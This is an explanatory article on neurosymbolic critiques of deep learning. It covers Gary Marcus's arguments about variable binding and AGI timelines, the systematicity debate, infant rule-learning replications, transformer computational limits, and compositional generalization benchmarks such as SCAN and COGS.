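# Neurosymbolic critiques of deep learning and the AI timeline claims built on them

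## Neural networks, symbols and the dispute over what general AI needs

Neurosymbolic critics of deep learning argue that neural networks, the learning systems behind today's chatbots and image generators, cannot reach general intelligence by themselves. In their view, these networks cannot reliably apply an abstract rule to cases unlike the ones they learned from, and need to be supplemented with methods from an older branch of AI that uses explicit symbols and rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is among the best-known advocates of this position and has concluded from it that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close.

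In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The vast majority said no, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). But a poll cannot settle a technical question, and this one predates the models of 2026.

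### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers representing the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the products, and passes a result to the next layer. The final layer's numbers represent the answer. The connection strengths are called weights. Everything the network has learned is stored in these weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

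Training sets a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In the simplest case, engineers collect many inputs paired with the right outputs and start from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and uses an algorithm called backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If L is the error, w one weight and η a small step size, the new weight is w − η · ∂L/∂w. The program repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the network that set off the current AI boom. It was designed to label photographs, had 60 million adjustable numbers, and trained on roughly a million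 pictures in about a thousand categories.

The training distribution is the range of cases that the source of those pictures tends to produce, such as many school buses standing upright and hardly any lying on their side in the snow. A case the network wasn't trained on is still within the distribution if it resembles the training examples, but is out-of-distribution if it differs from them systematically.

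Marcus has illustrated the difference for more than 25 years with an experiment he ran in the late 1990s. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks could then copy even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on odd numbers. Given 1111 (fifteen), a network would return 1110 (fourteen), because the last digit had always been 0 in training. Adding units or layers did not help. These were tiny networks of a kind then popular in cognitive science, and Marcus notes in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that success or failure in such tests depends heavily on how the experimenter represents the problem. The experiment illustrates the idea well but does not measure how any current system performs.

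A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. Because the passage already contains the right answer, nobody has to label it, so the training set can be enormous. To generate text, software repeatedly picks a likely next word using the model's probabilities and appends it. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems that a program can mark. Marcus grants that language models are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but he objected to the interviewer Leah Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function."

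### One task done two ways

A symbolic system is a program that manipulates explicit symbols by explicit rules, such as a logic engine, a route planner or ordinary code. Marcus names four ingredients, all familiar from school algebra. In y = x + 2, x is a variable, a number such as 12 is an instance, setting x to 12 is a binding, and addition is an operation. The formula holds for every number, including numbers nobody has ever put into it. Marcus worries most about neural networks' lack of variable binding, the temporary attachment of a value to a placeholder.

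Suppose the task is to reverse a list, so that A, B, C becomes C, B, A. A programmer would write a rule that counts the items, n, and moves the item at each position i to position n + 1 − i. With three items, the first moves to position 3, the second stays in place, and the third moves to position 1. The rule doesn't depend on particular items or a particular length, so it works for four thousand surnames as well as for three letters, and it is correct before anyone runs it. But the program didn't learn the rule, because a person had to understand the problem well enough to write it.

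To train a network on the same task, an engineer might generate a hundred thousand lists of up to six letters, each with its reversal, and let backpropagation adjust the weights. A suitable network will soon reverse six-letter lists that were not in the collection, but its performance on forty-letter lists is much less certain. Its weights may amount to the general rule or to a patchwork that happens to work for short lists. Both fit the training examples equally well, so the training does not determine which one the network learns, and only a test on longer lists can show how it handles them. Marcus cites a system for learning arithmetic that could correctly add strings of up to six ones but failed with seven or more. He compares it to a FOR loop, an instruction to repeat a step a set number of times, that is reliable only for counts below seven.

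A language model can also write the reversal rule as a few lines of Python, which an ordinary computer then runs. The result is a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, which combines a trained network with a symbolic one. In pure deep learning, by contrast, the network produces its answer without any external code, search procedure or checker. Researchers dispute how much symbolic machinery a system must contain to count as neurosymbolic, and the question matters now that coding agents, language models that write and run programs, are everyday products. Scientific American calls the definition blurry, and Marcus himself speaks there of "a very large universe" of possible designs.

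Symbolic methods also have a poor record where the world is messy. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write common sense down as logical statements, and it now holds more than 25 million of them. One is that people love their children. This is true of most people but not all, so a logic engine that treats it as a rule will draw false conclusions about the exceptions. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea," though she uses symbolic methods where they make her robots better.

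### General AI and the scaling hypothesis

AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but more exact definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 against that standard from 0 to 100%, using the kinds of test batteries that psychologists give people. The systems of that period were strong on knowledge but very weak on some basic faculties, such as storing long-term memories. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, this one does not state whether an AI passes if it performs only when someone prompts it.

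In 2020, Marcus's own target was what he called robust AI, meaning systems that apply what they know as systematically and reliably as one would expect of an ordinary adult. He described this as more modest than AGI, but it is more demanding in one respect, because a system could do very well on average across many tests and still fail too unpredictably to be relied on. Some of the disagreement over how far AI has come arises because people judge it by different standards, some by AGI and others by robust AI.

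The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more data, computing power and model size are enough to reach general AI. Its main empirical support dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improved in a regular way as model size and training data increased. Hardly anyone disputes that scale helps, but critics dispute that it is enough. Marcus objected in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, that this regular improvement is in predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the so-called scaling laws are observed trends, like Moore's law for computer chips, and may stop holding.

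The best-known case on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton argued that over seventy years researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and general methods with more computing power had repeatedly overtaken them. Marcus answered that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, come from closed domains, whereas common sense is open-ended. In 2025 Sutton still said that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "is probably a mistake." But the general methods he recommends are search and learning, and Marcus counts tree search, in which a program works through possible moves and replies, as symbolic. A developer could therefore follow Sutton's advice against hand-written knowledge and still build what Marcus would call a hybrid.

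### Gary Marcus and a common misreading

Marcus came to AI from the study of how children learn language. In 1992 he, Steven Pinker and other colleagues published a monograph on errors such as "goed" for "went". Their explanation was already a hybrid, combining a rule for regular verbs with a network-like memory for irregular ones. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes how networks of neurons could be organized to manipulate symbols, and argues that they would explain language better than networks without symbols. He was a professor at New York University and founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and later Robust AI. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) lists ten concerns about the technique, including its need for large amounts of data, its opacity and its trouble telling causes from correlations. His 2022 Nautilus essay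 directed his criticism at scaling. He has since testified before the US Senate, written the book *Taming Silicon Valley*, and used his newsletter to publish predictions with specific dates and offer bets on them.

Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning should be kept as "one tool among many," though readers often infer from a title like *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that he wants it thrown out. He compared it to a power screwdriver for people who also need hammers and pliers, and said other techniques must supplement it if AI is to become general. His emphasis has since shifted, and in the 2022 essay he predicts that deep learning will prove only "a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI requires. He doesn't think symbols alone would be enough either. He called purely symbolic systems brittle in 2018, and in 2020 he pointed out that the machinery of variables and operations explains nothing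 about learning. He told Hoffmann that even combining the two approaches would not be sufficient for a system that can observe something and work out how it is built.

A pure deep learning system would be strong evidence against him if, on problems far from its training examples, it reliably did what he says requires symbols. An impressive feat by a neural network does not refute him by itself. A hybrid's success supports him only if the symbolic part contributed something the network could not have done alone.

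### From missing abilities to long timelines

Marcus appears to have made the whole argument at the Bug Bash conference in 2026, judging by the summary accompanying Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. The argument consists of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Neural networks on their own lack certain abilities, such as variable binding and reliable abstraction | The theoretical argument about systematic thought; controlled experiments with new combinations of familiar parts; studies of what goes on inside trained networks |
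| Scaling will not supply those abilities | Tests of successive large models on altered problems; error rates in deployed systems |
| General AI therefore needs hybrids | Comparisons of hybrids with pure networks; the success of coding agents and AI mathematics |
| General AI is therefore not near | The record of predictions and bets; economic data, which show how much human work AI can yet take over |

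These claims do not follow automatically from one another. A network may lack an ability at one size and have it at a larger one. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and gave the example of "schmister," an invented word for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Two years later he gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, a problem in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. The model's answer for the number remaining was seventeen. Today's chatbots handle both examples easily. Either scale and further training supplied the missing abilities, or the failures now occur in more unusual cases. Determining which is true requires testing the models on carefully altered problems.

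Even if scaling falls short, symbols may not be the remedy, because a new kind of neural network might work instead. In 2020, Marcus considered proposals of this sort from the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and judged, with sympathy, that they would not suffice. Because that research was still under way, the failures of existing networks are not enough to support his judgment.

The last step is the weakest as it stands, because if general AI needs hybrids and the leading companies are already building them, that need is no reason to expect a long wait. Marcus himself says the companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar environments. It scored 99% with a different harness, the software around a model that runs its tools and checks. The testers reported that Astra wrote compact symbolic models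 of those environments for its own use. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" but insisted that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was and that the score did not prove AGI.

Marcus's timeline therefore depends on a further premise, that general AI also needs better models of the world, better reasoning about time and space, and a way to extract structured representations from raw data, and that these will take at least a decade. He leaves some room for doubt. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, conceded that the system behind them might be a legitimate step toward AGI. He thought it might instead be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a symbolic program that verifies formal proofs, with no generality outside fields where a machine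 can check the answer. He complained that OpenAI had published too little about its method for anyone to tell.

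## The theoretical argument: rules, variables and systematic thought

The claim that neural networks on their own lack certain abilities is older than deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a network of simple connected units. They argued that human thinking does not work that way, though they did not deny that such networks could do useful work. Their main evidence was the systematicity of thought, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think others with a related structure.

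### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl and yet be unable to think that the girl loves John.
2. This needs explaining, and the only explanation on offer is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
3. Connectionist networks have no parts and arrangements of this kind. They have units that are more or less active, and connections that pass the activity along.
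4. So the mind, at the level at which it represents the world, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a network with someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. Such a person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected most animals to be systematic too, and would have been surprised by a creature that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never the reverse.

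They left networks one possible role, carrying out the operations of a symbolic system much as transistors carry out those of a program. *Systematicity redux*, a later philosophical paper, summarizes the dilemma this creates for connectionists. Networks are inadequate as a theory of the mind if they cannot explain systematicity, and they are no alternative to a symbolic system if they explain it by implementing one.

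That is a problem for a psychologist who wants to do without symbols, but not necessarily for an AI engineer. A network that came to implement a symbolic system in its weights through training alone would have the ability in question and still be pure deep learning. So even if every premise of the 1988 argument is true, it does not show that AI needs a separate symbolic part.

The premises can also be challenged. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations into networks, so the lack of such representations could not be what divided the two camps. Representations made of parts in a particular arrangement also permit systematicity without guaranteeing it, since a programmer can easily write a grammar that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John."

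### Smolensky's tensor products

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published the best-known method for representing structure in a neural network. He assigns a vector, which is a list of numbers, to each role in a sentence, such as agent (the one who loves) or patient (the one loved). Whatever fills a role, such as John or the girl, gets a vector too. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which produces a grid called a tensor product. The sum of these grids represents the sentence.

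Let agent be (1, 1) and patient (1, −1), and let John be (1, 0, 1) and the girl (0, 1, 1). Leaving out the verb, "John loves the girl" comes out like this:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| The girl as patient | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Sum | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2, 0 |

We can recover the agent by multiplying each row of the sum by the agent vector, number by number, adding the products and dividing by 2. The 2 is the agent vector multiplied by itself in the same way. The rows give (1 + 1)/2 = 1, (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and (2 + 0)/2 = 1, so the result is (1, 0, 1), the vector for John. The same procedure with the patient vector gives (0, 1, 1), the girl. "The girl loves John" uses the same vectors but has a different sum, with rows (1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles, so multiplying one by the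 other gives zero.

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter from the paperback of *The Algebraic Mind*, grants that tensor products need far fewer units than a network that reserves one for every possible binding. With 128 fillers and 4 roles, he counts 23 units for tensor products, compared with 512 for the other network. The saving shrinks somewhat if the tensor-product network must add several bindings together and separate them again, because each role vector then needs at least as many numbers as there are roles. A new name requires only a new vector. But he points out that a tensor product only stores a binding, and that the network needs further machinery to copy, compare or combine what it has stored.

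Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John's vector, unlike the word "John" in a sentence, is not literally present in the summed grid and so cannot cause anything the system does next. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed Smolensky's scheme among several answers to the 1988 challenge and found it generally unclear whether those answers met the challenge. The more important limitation for AI is that Smolensky chose the method of binding himself, and his example does not show that a network would learn it from data.

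### Why the last digit never gets copied

Marcus (1998) moved the argument from what networks can represent to what they can learn. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, he accepts that a network can copy any binary number if its weights strongly connect each input digit to the matching output digit. But he argues that backpropagation will not find those weights if every training example is an even number.

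The network in his even-numbers experiment had ten input units, ten output units and ten hidden units in between. It copied all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers without trouble when he trained it on the full set, and failed on the odd ones only when he left them out of training. The reason lies in the rule that changes the weights. For a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit, the change is

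Δw = η · (t − o) · o · (1 − o) · h

η is again the step size, t is the right answer for that output unit, o is the unit's actual output (between 0 and 1), and h is the activity of the hidden unit. For the last digit, t is 0 in every example, so the change is −η · o² · (1 − o) · h, which is never positive. If the output starts at 0.5, with η = 0.1 and h = 1, the weight falls by 0.0125. It keeps falling until the output is close to 0. At an output of 0.02 the change is only about 0.00004, so learning has practically stopped and the unit stays off.

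The other nine output units have each learned to match their own input digit, but their targets and errors do not appear in the formula and so do not affect the last unit's update. Marcus calls this output independence. The input side has a similar problem, because the change to a connection leaving an input unit is proportional to that unit's activity. The last input unit is at 0 throughout training, so its connections keep their random starting weights. When the network is then given an odd number, that unit sends a signal through untrained connections towards an output unit that has learned to output 0 whatever the input.

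The output units influence one another indirectly, through the hidden units they share. Marcus argues that this indirect influence is not enough, since each output unit must still learn separately how to use the hidden units. He concedes that the network makes no mathematical mistake, though people given the same examples prefer to copy the input.

Earlier practice with the last digit didn't help either. Marcus trained a network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, and then to reverse strings using only even numbers. It failed to reverse the odd ones. Success depends on whether the training examples for that particular function included the digit's values.

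The result applies only to inputs outside what he calls the training space, which contains every input made entirely of feature values that occurred in training, even in new combinations. Odd numbers lie outside it because no training example had a final 1. He leaves open how well a network will do on inputs inside the space, such as the even numbers he held back. Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 network for family relationships, for instance, learned 100 of 104 facts about two families, then got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another. It could infer nothing about a new relative, who would need a new, untrained unit. Later benchmarks such as SCAN mostly test new combinations of familiar parts, so failures on them do not follow from this derivation.

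### How the coding changes the answer

The same kind of training gives the opposite result if one unit represents the whole number. Suppose a network has one input x, one weight w and the output w · x, and is trained on the pairs 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 6 and 6, 8 and 8. The only weight that fits is 1, so the network returns 7 for 7 and 3,252 for 3,252. The same design prevents it from learning most other things, such as a telephone directory, where the numbers follow no rule.

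Critics of the 1998 paper also suggested a moving window, in which a control mechanism slides a tiny network along the string and the network copies one digit at a time. This works for odd numbers too. Marcus replied that both designs are really symbolic systems, because the single unit is a variable holding a value and the window carries out the instruction "repeat for each digit: copy it."

If every successful network counts as a disguised symbolic system, no network can refute the thesis. But Marcus offers a criterion. A network implements a symbolic procedure if it makes the same predictions and its internal states correspond to the procedure's steps. Researchers can check this by looking inside the network, though they may disagree about how close the correspondence must be.

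### The infant experiments

The derivation counts against networks as models of the mind only if people generalize outside the training space. Adults clearly can. When shown that W X H becomes H X W, they turn S O C into C O S, although none of those letters was in the example. Marcus and three colleagues (1999) tested seven-month-olds for a similar ability in three experiments with 16 infants each. The infants heard about two minutes of synthetic speech made of three-word "sentences" that all followed one pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). They then heard sentences made entirely of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe," while an observer timed how long the infants looked towards a flashing light by the loudspeaker.

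| Patterns compared | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with sounds chosen to rule out cues from phonetic features | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can extract rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third." In their simulations, a standard word-predicting network failed because each new word had its own untrained unit.

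By Marcus's count, connectionists produced at least nine models of the infant data in less than a year. Thomas Shultz used one unit for each position in the sentence and represented each word as a number, so that a single weight could copy any word. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained a network with signals from an outside program that checked whether two syllables were the same. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus built two versions of a network, and only the version that compared each new word with stored ones matched the infants.

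Marcus argued that these models succeeded by including an operation that applies to every value of a variable. But Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes's network had no such operation and still learned new sentences faster when they followed the familiar pattern, which arguably reproduces the original result. Marcus rejected their network because of a further experiment, in which infants looked longer at "fe wo wo," whereas the network predicted longer looks at "fe wo fe."

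Two later studies failed to replicate the infant result. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the study with the original sounds and 96 infants at four Dutch laboratories. Average looking times were 6.52 seconds for the familiar pattern and 6.60 for the unfamiliar one. The syllables were synthetic English, which may have been strange to Dutch infants, and two of the laboratories had technical faults. But Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect. Only one of the 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning.

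An earlier meta-analysis of more than 60 experiments found an overall effect, but Geambașu and colleagues note that it also found signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. Looking time is an indirect measure, and McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) caution in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that infant methods have limitations that larger samples cannot remove. Infants may therefore have the ability without showing it in this test. Still, the 1999 study is no longer good evidence that people have rule-learning machinery before they can talk. This doesn't affect the adult examples, but adults have had decades of experience and may have learned some of their readiness to generalize.

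### Shared weights and attention

The derivation assumes that each connection learns separately, but modern networks are designed to work differently. The transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, applies the same weights at every position in a text. If it reads a binary number one digit at a time, it can use what it learns about copying a 1 near the beginning to copy a 1 at the end. This makes the general rule easier to learn, but the network also receives information about position, so it could still learn instead that the last digit is always 0.

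Transformers also have a mechanism called attention, which moves information between positions. At each position, the network computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, called a key, from each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight α its position receives, and the weights add up to 1. The network then computes the weighted sum α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where each v is a vector carrying the content of one position. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, attention copies that position's content, whatever it is. This is close to variable binding, with the query specifying a placeholder and the copied content filling it.

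Some language models use the same vector to represent a word in the input and to score it as a possible output. Copying a word's vector then raises that word's score, even if the word was never the right answer in training, so output independence in Marcus's sense no longer holds. Training can still lower the scores of words that never occur as answers, so the model may still fail to produce them. In practice the problem seldom arises in this form, because language models assemble unfamiliar words from fragments. "Blicket," one of Marcus's invented words, consists of familiar fragments and so falls inside the training space.

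Marcus can fairly reply that he called in 1998 for networks with built-in mechanisms for variables, and that attention is built in. But attention is trained by backpropagation like the rest of the network and needs no separate logic engine. His derivation is sound for the networks he studied and supports the view that architecture matters, but not the stronger view that a network must have a separate symbolic system. Researchers can check whether attention learns to copy in this way by examining trained models.

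### What a transformer can compute

Other theorems concern the limits of the transformer itself. It has a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it can perform in sequence before producing the next word does not grow with the length of the input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this seriously restricts what a transformer can compute. If its numbers have realistic, limited precision, every problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC0, the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when their gates can take majority votes.

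Adding and multiplying long numbers both belong to TC0. Complexity theorists have long assumed that TC0 is smaller than a related class called NC1. If they are right, tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps falls outside TC0, and no amount of training will teach a transformer of fixed size to give the cups' final order in one pass for every length of series.

The restriction disappears if the model can write down intermediate results and read them back, since every word it writes adds another pass through the network. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any machine with finitely many states, including one that tracks the cups, if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the length of the input. Slightly generalized transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary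 computer can solve in polynomial time. Current reasoning models routinely write such steps. By the standard Marcus applied to the moving window, the loop that feeds each word back might count as symbolic machinery, but few people would call a chatbot a hybrid because of it.

Theorems of this kind show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Marcus made the same objection in 1998 to proofs that networks can approximate any function. Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is a simple example. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak hand-built a transformer that solves it for strings of any length, although transformers trained on examples had struggled to learn it. The impossibility results are firmer because they hold for every possible set of weights, but they apply only to models that must answer without intermediate steps.

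### Valid code without a separate grammar

Language models that write computer code show that a network can reproduce the behavior of a symbolic system without having a separate symbolic part. Python's grammar is a set of explicit rules. An "if" statement needs a condition, a colon and code to run, and the condition can contain nested expressions. A language model learns mostly from examples of code and has no separate grammar checker, yet the programs it writes are almost always grammatical.

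It is harder to say how the network produces grammatical Python. It may have learned something equivalent to Python's rules, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would call an implementation, or it may rely on many patterns that match the rules on nearly all the code people write. We cannot tell which from grammatical output alone, and grammatical code may still do the wrong thing.

A critic might therefore ask what happens when the rules change. Python 3.8, released in 2019, let programmers assign a value in the middle of an expression with the new symbol ":=". A programmer could read the rule once and start using it, whereas a model trained only on older code would have no examples to imitate. But current models can often use an unfamiliar construct correctly when its documentation is in the prompt. Marcus's derivation does not rule out this kind of learning, because it is about how training changes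 weights, and a model's weights do not change while it reads a prompt.

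## Controlled experiments on compositional generalization

Marcus's 1998 derivation leaves open how well a network handles new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization and usually test it with an artificial language. They write a small grammar, have a program generate sentences with their correct interpretations, keep certain combinations out of the training set, and test the network on those combinations. Every word in the test also occurs in training, so a learner that had worked out the rules could interpret the test sentences. The experimenters also know exactly what the network was trained on, which is almost impossible with a chatbot trained on much of the web.

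### SCAN and the "jump" test

The best known of these languages is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has 20,910 commands to an imaginary agent, all made from 13 words, and the network must translate each command into a sequence of actions.

In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left," the word "after" means that the second half comes first. To walk around left, the agent turns left and walks, four times over, which gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. To jump opposite left, it turns left twice, so that it faces backwards, and then jumps, which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP. An answer is correct only if it consists of exactly these eleven actions in this order.

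Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network from scratch and divided the commands in four ways. Recurrent networks read and write one word at a time and were standard in machine translation at the time.

| Division | Training set | Test set | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
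| "Turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and every command without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" by itself, and every command without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

One network got about 93% of new commands right after training on only 4% of the language, so the networks were not simply memorizing. But when commands are divided randomly between training and testing, nearly every piece of a test command has already occurred somewhere in training, and the network can recombine those pieces.

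The "jump" test was probably harder than the "turn left" test because JUMP appeared in training only in the answer to "jump" by itself. LTURN also appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left," so the training data showed how it fits into longer sequences. The network's representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk," but its representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command. When Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose gradually, to 38.3% with 8 of them and 88.4% with 32. A learner that treated "jump" as a value for a variable would not have needed these extra examples. Even in the successful "turn left" test, one network oddly got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

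The length result is harder to interpret. Accuracy for the best network rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when the experimenters gave it the correct number of actions, so part of the problem was that it ended its output at the wrong point. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase like "walk around left thrice," which needs 24 actions by itself and is therefore too long to appear in training. The test thus combines longer outputs with a pattern missing from the training data. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) had already argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalization it was designed to test. Models that did well on it did not necessarily do well at translating actions back into commands.

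### New words and new structures

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced CFQ, a larger benchmark in which a model must turn questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" into database queries. A program generates the questions and records which rules, and which combinations of rules, it used for each. *-CFQ* (2020) explains that the designers then choose training and test sets in which the individual rules are about equally common but the combinations differ as much as possible. For three standard types of network, accuracy fell steadily as the combinations diverged. This divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11 to 22% for differences in length. These results are better evidence than SCAN's length test that the networks had difficulty with new combinations themselves.

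Kim and Linzen (2020) built *COGS*, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Networks scored 96 to 99% on sentences like those in training but only 16 to 35% on kinds of sentences withheld from training. Scores also varied by 6 to 8 points depending on the random starting weights.

COGS tests networks on 21 kinds of sentence withheld from training. In 18 of them, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but the network has not seen the two together. For example, a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject must handle it as an object. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three kinds require new structures. They either use phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects when training used them only as objects, or nest clauses more deeply than in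 training. Networks do much worse on new structures, so an average over all 21 kinds mostly reflects the easier task. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), a later benchmark called SLOG corrects this imbalance by adding 17 structural kinds.

Some of the failure on COGS has little to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that incidental details of the formulas strongly affect scores. For instance, COGS numbers its variables by the position of the word in the sentence, so a longer subject changes the numbers in the rest of the formula. A network could interpret the sentence correctly and still get the numbers wrong.

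### What raised the scores

Within a few years, several methods solved SCAN almost completely. One was data augmentation, in which a program makes extra training examples by recombining parts of existing ones. For example, because "run" and "jump" both work as commands, it might turn "run twice" into "jump twice." This adds to the training set the kind of combination that the test was meant to withhold.

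Other researchers designed special architectures. The system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scored 99.59% on SCAN after training on random grammars instead of SCAN's own examples, but it needs a specification of the grammar it will use. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) objects that such drastic architectural changes have not been shown to work at scale outside these benchmarks.

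Pretraining, or first training a network on a large body of other material, also helped, and it didn't have to be designed around the test. Orhan (2021) reported in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* that networks pretrained only on non-English text, or only on computer code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than networks trained from scratch. Both benchmarks are in English, so the benefit can't have come mainly from familiar English phrases. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered the scores.

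In 2022 large language models reached near-perfect scores on SCAN with no further training. The method, from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), uses two prompts. One contains 8 worked examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones, and the other 14 examples of translating commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates this with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice." The model first splits it into "look right," "look around right," "look around right thrice" and "walk twice." It then translates "look right," and its answer goes into the prompt for "look around right," and so on up to the full command.

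This gave 99.7% on SCAN, against 16% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports both figures. The same prompts gave only 76.0% and 60.7% with two other models, so the result also depended on the model. Still, a person who understood the grammar had decided how to break the commands down. SCAN has only about 20 rules, which is why 8 examples were enough, and few real tasks are so small. The procedure also passes the pieces to the model one at a time, so it is arguably a simple hybrid already.

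### Practice on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023) returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in Nature. They used a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no symbolic parts, and changed only the training. They trained it on 100,000 tiny languages, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Every language had four words for colored circles and three for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one and "fep" means "show the previous circle three times," then "dax fep" is red red red. If "blicket" puts the second circle between two copies of the first, "wif blicket dax" is green red green.

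Each training episode gave the network 14 worked examples from one language, along with new phrases to translate. Because the meanings changed between episodes, the network could not rely on memorizing them and had to infer them from the examples. In the test, it received examples from a language it had not been trained on, with its weights fixed. Lake and Baroni call this meta-learning because the network learns how to learn a new language.

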